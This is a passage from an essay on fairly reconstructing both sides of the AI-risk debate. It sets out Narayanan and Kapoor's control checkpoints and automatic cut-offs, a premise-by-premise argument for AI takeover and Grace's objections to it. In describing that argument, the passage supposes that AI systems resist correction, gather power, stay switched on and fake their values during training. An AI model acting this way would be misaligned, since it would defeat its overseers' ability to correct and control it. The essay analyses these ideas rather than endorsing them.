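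The second premise is their answer to the paperclip maximiser. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

They borrow from other branches of engineering for the third premise. A fail-safe returns a faulty system to a harmless state. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when some measurement crosses a limit. Stock exchanges set up breakers of this kind after a sudden crash in 2010, to which automated trading apparently contributed. The security rule of "least privilege" gives each program only the access its task requires.

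| | Checkpoints argument, as Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt it | Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Possible, for the sake of argument | Incoherent as people usually conceive it |
| **When people intervene** | At a few large decisions | Whenever an organisation decides what a system may do |
| **Means** | Refusing to build it, withholding resources or weapons, shutting it down | Trials, audits, limited access, automatic cut-offs |
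| **Main point of attack** | A superintelligence could get round the later checkpoints | Organisations may hand over power too soon, or AI may outclass people who have AI tools |

The reconstruction included the idea that people will get many opportunities to intervene. It left out the automatic safeguards, which don't depend on anyone noticing the danger in time, and the claim that people with AI tools can keep up. That claim is Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the objection that a superintelligence could outwit the people controlling it. To maintain the objection, their critics have to show that AI would outclass even people with AI helpers, or that the helpers would be untrustworthy.

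Their account also contains admissions that an opponent could use. They exclude military AI from the analysis, although access to weapons is one of the most important checkpoints. They accept that market pressure and regulators have done a poor job of making social media safe. They even allow that a careless company could be big enough to bring down civilisation along with itself, though they see such concentration of power as the larger problem.

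Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider themselves AI sceptics, and their doubts here are about catastrophe, not AI's importance. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide their work into four questions about the speed of change, the future of labour, readiness for catastrophe, and policy. A critic who responds only to what they wrote about catastrophe addresses just one of these questions.

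In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly because they felt that Scott Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They had predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple tools. Alexander answered that there was no reason for evolution on the African savannah to have perfected human forecasting. But they had already argued that human ability comes more from tools and knowledge than from biology. Alexander had quoted them accurately and at length, but they thought he missed the point because he read the prediction without the premises behind it.

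A reconstruction should also date the position it describes, because positions change. The 2025 guide says its argument applies even if AI starts improving its own capabilities, because the limits on its power lie outside the system. In a talk the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. That claim is more cautious, although he added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were founding a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects for self-improving AI. They listed alignment as one defence among many and resilience as the most neglected. A critic who answers only the 2025 version may be attacking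 a claim that its proponents would now qualify.

Going to the source does not always prevent confusion. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI systems that could make most of a chief executive's big decisions. The member could not see what was normal about that and asked other readers for help. The 2025 essay describes people keeping control and spending more and more of their working lives supervising AI, but it does not settle how much advice they would take from it. Other readers can only guess at the answer, which Narayanan could give in a sentence.

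### From robots that hate people to misspecified goals

Suppose all a reader knows about people worried about AI risk is a joke about robots that wake up, decide they hate people and kill everyone. Pinker's "malevolent" Doomsday Computer is a more polished version of this joke. He doesn't attribute the computer to anyone, so there is no quotation to trace.

The joke does have some basis. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls that "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. He thought their language resembled religion or science fiction. Amodei is worried about AI himself, so he is conceding this about his own side. He adds that many people had been thinking about the risks soberly for years, which is a reason to look beyond the sensational voices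 for the best case.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun conceded that machines with moronic goals and no safeguards could be dangerous. A reader who knows only the critics can work out from this that a serious version of the worry would be about machines' goals, not hatred of humans.

Grace supplies an outline of what she calls the basic case, based on countless conversations with people who worry about AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues give a similar account that makes the role of instrumental convergence plainer. Together they yield this argument:

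1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because such systems are valuable and because training may produce them unintentionally.
2. Those goals will probably conflict with human interests, because nobody can fully specify what people want or reliably give a system the goals its developers chose.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and stop people from changing the goal.
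4. Together, such systems will be able to take control from people, either quickly or by gradually gathering power.

Therefore, if people build superhuman AI, they will probably lose control of the future.

The argument does not require a machine to dislike anybody. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the second premise with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat. Grace's example is an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a while and then, once it had enough influence, pursue revenue in ways that harmed everyone.

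The written-out version also shows why people who accept the same reasoning can reach very different estimates. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is 41%. At 95% each, it is 81%, and at 50% each, it is 6%. These figures apply only to this argument, and AI might cause disaster in some other way.

Grace found gaps in every part of the outline. On whether AI will pursue goals, she notes that a system can push towards a result without seizing every opportunity to achieve it. A household robot could tidy reliably by following a vast number of simple rules, without trying to acquire more resources. Companies might prefer such systems because a relentless pursuer of goals would be hard to use safely. She also suggested that demand would be mostly for tools that transform inputs. That now looks less likely because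 AI companies have since put great effort into building agents, though this doesn't show how relentlessly those agents pursue goals.

On whether the goals will conflict with human ones, she questions Yudkowsky's view that human values are so fragile that leaving out just one could ruin the future. A picture of a face without a nose is badly wrong too, but AI trained on photographs of faces does not leave out noses. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, the errors may be small. Small errors might be tolerable, since people already live with others whose values differ from theirs. She warns that a system could pretend to have the right values during training, in which case the error could be any size.

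She disputes the idea that almost any goal leads to a bid for power by pointing out that she would like some good romance but has never thought of taking over the universe to get it, since that would help only a little and take far too much effort. A powerful AI would find a takeover easier than she would, but the general argument does not establish whether it would be easy enough to be worth attempting.

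Finally, she doubts that being cleverer than a person is enough to overpower humanity. People get most of their power from knowledge and tools that others have built up. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann. However, AI might be better than people at absorbing that shared knowledge, and many AI systems could work together.

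Her most useful test is to replace "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, seek resources and can do far more than any individual. The argument as written therefore applies to them too, yet few people expect corporations to end the world. People who hold the argument would probably answer that corporations consist of human beings, who can refuse orders, and that they do not surpass humanity in intelligence. Grace agrees that such differences might matter, but says the argument must then mention them. People who hold it would accept that addition, because they already believe that superhuman AI would not need human staff.

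Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely, so she is a good person to approve the reconstruction for the moderately concerned. Yudkowsky might well reject her wording of a premise or two, so he would need to be asked separately.

### What hostile summaries cannot supply

Both reconstructions depended on texts that a hostile summary would not have contained. A critic's concession can show that a better argument exists and roughly what it is about, but not its steps. A reader could get the second premise above from LeCun's remark about moronic goals, but not the third, that even a harmless-looking goal gives a system reasons to resist correction.

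Reading more critics helps less than one might expect, because they may all omit a side's best argument for the same reason, that it is hard to answer. If three critics each had a 50% chance of mentioning the argument, all three would omit it one time in eight if their choices were independent, and more often if they shared a reason to omit it.

Critics' summaries are also a poor guide to what a side considers central. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed self-improving AI, because his own expectations depend on it. They said little about it because they did not believe better technical design could remove the obstacles to deploying AI. A reader who reconstructed their case from his reply would have built it around a subject they thought secondary.

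Hostile summaries also don't convey how confident people are. Narayanan and Kapoor described what they considered the median outcome, gave no probabilities, and wrote that they did not know what would follow the world they described. An opponent can easily turn this into a prediction that superintelligence will never matter.

### Asking a language model

A chatbot can do some of this work. Koçak and colleagues' reviewers accepted nearly all the chains of reasoning that language models had extracted from podcast transcripts, which suggests that models can set out an argument well when given the speaker's words. Asking a model for "the doomers' best argument" without giving it a text is riskier.

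*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how question wording affected ten models' answers on political topics. Swapping one side's vocabulary for the other's moved the models' stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building one side's assumptions into the question moved it by 1.14. Changing only the vocabulary reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. Models also shifted towards liberal positions when a short biography identified the user as liberal.

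The experiment measured what models supported, not how fairly they restated a view. But a model that adopts a question's assumptions could plausibly also carry them into a summary. Someone who asks why people think robots will hate us may get a summary about hatred. It is safer to give the model a text that the side recommends, keep one's own opinion out of the request, and ask again in the other side's vocabulary. If the two summaries differ, the reader can check the text to see which is right. A model's approval of a summary cannot replace approval from someone who holds the view, because the model may be agreeing with the person who asked.

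### When a repair goes too far

Each repair to an argument can look reasonable even if together they produce an iron man. For example, a reader repairing "Just unplug it" might first add that people should act early, while AI still depends on them for power and chips. Richards and his colleagues would accept this, since they wrote something very similar. The reader might then add automatic cut-offs that work even if nobody notices the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that, but Schmidt's remark was about people noticing the danger.

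Next, the reader decides that Swoboda and colleagues are right about the later checkpoints, and concludes that governments must forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. This is no longer a sceptic's argument, though it may be the strongest version yet and it fits the words "don't build one". Most people who want a ban are on the concerned side. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may develop powerful AI, because they think it would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

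A repair can also make an argument true but useless. Swoboda and colleagues also rebuilt the argument that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness and malice, so work on those failings makes special study of AI takeover largely unnecessary. Critics might describe a disaster in which nobody behaved badly, such as one where separate teams made harmless discoveries that became dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination was a human failing too. But by that standard every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the argument no longer shows which precautions are unnecessary.

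It helps to record who said what. In the unplugging case, Schmidt said that people would notice and switch the machine off, Swoboda and colleagues supplied the list of checkpoints, and the reader added the premise that people would succeed at one of them. If someone who holds the view rejects an addition, the reader can remove it and keep the rest. A rejected addition may still be a good argument, and a critic can answer it as something sceptics could say, while making clear that the sceptics quoted have not said it.
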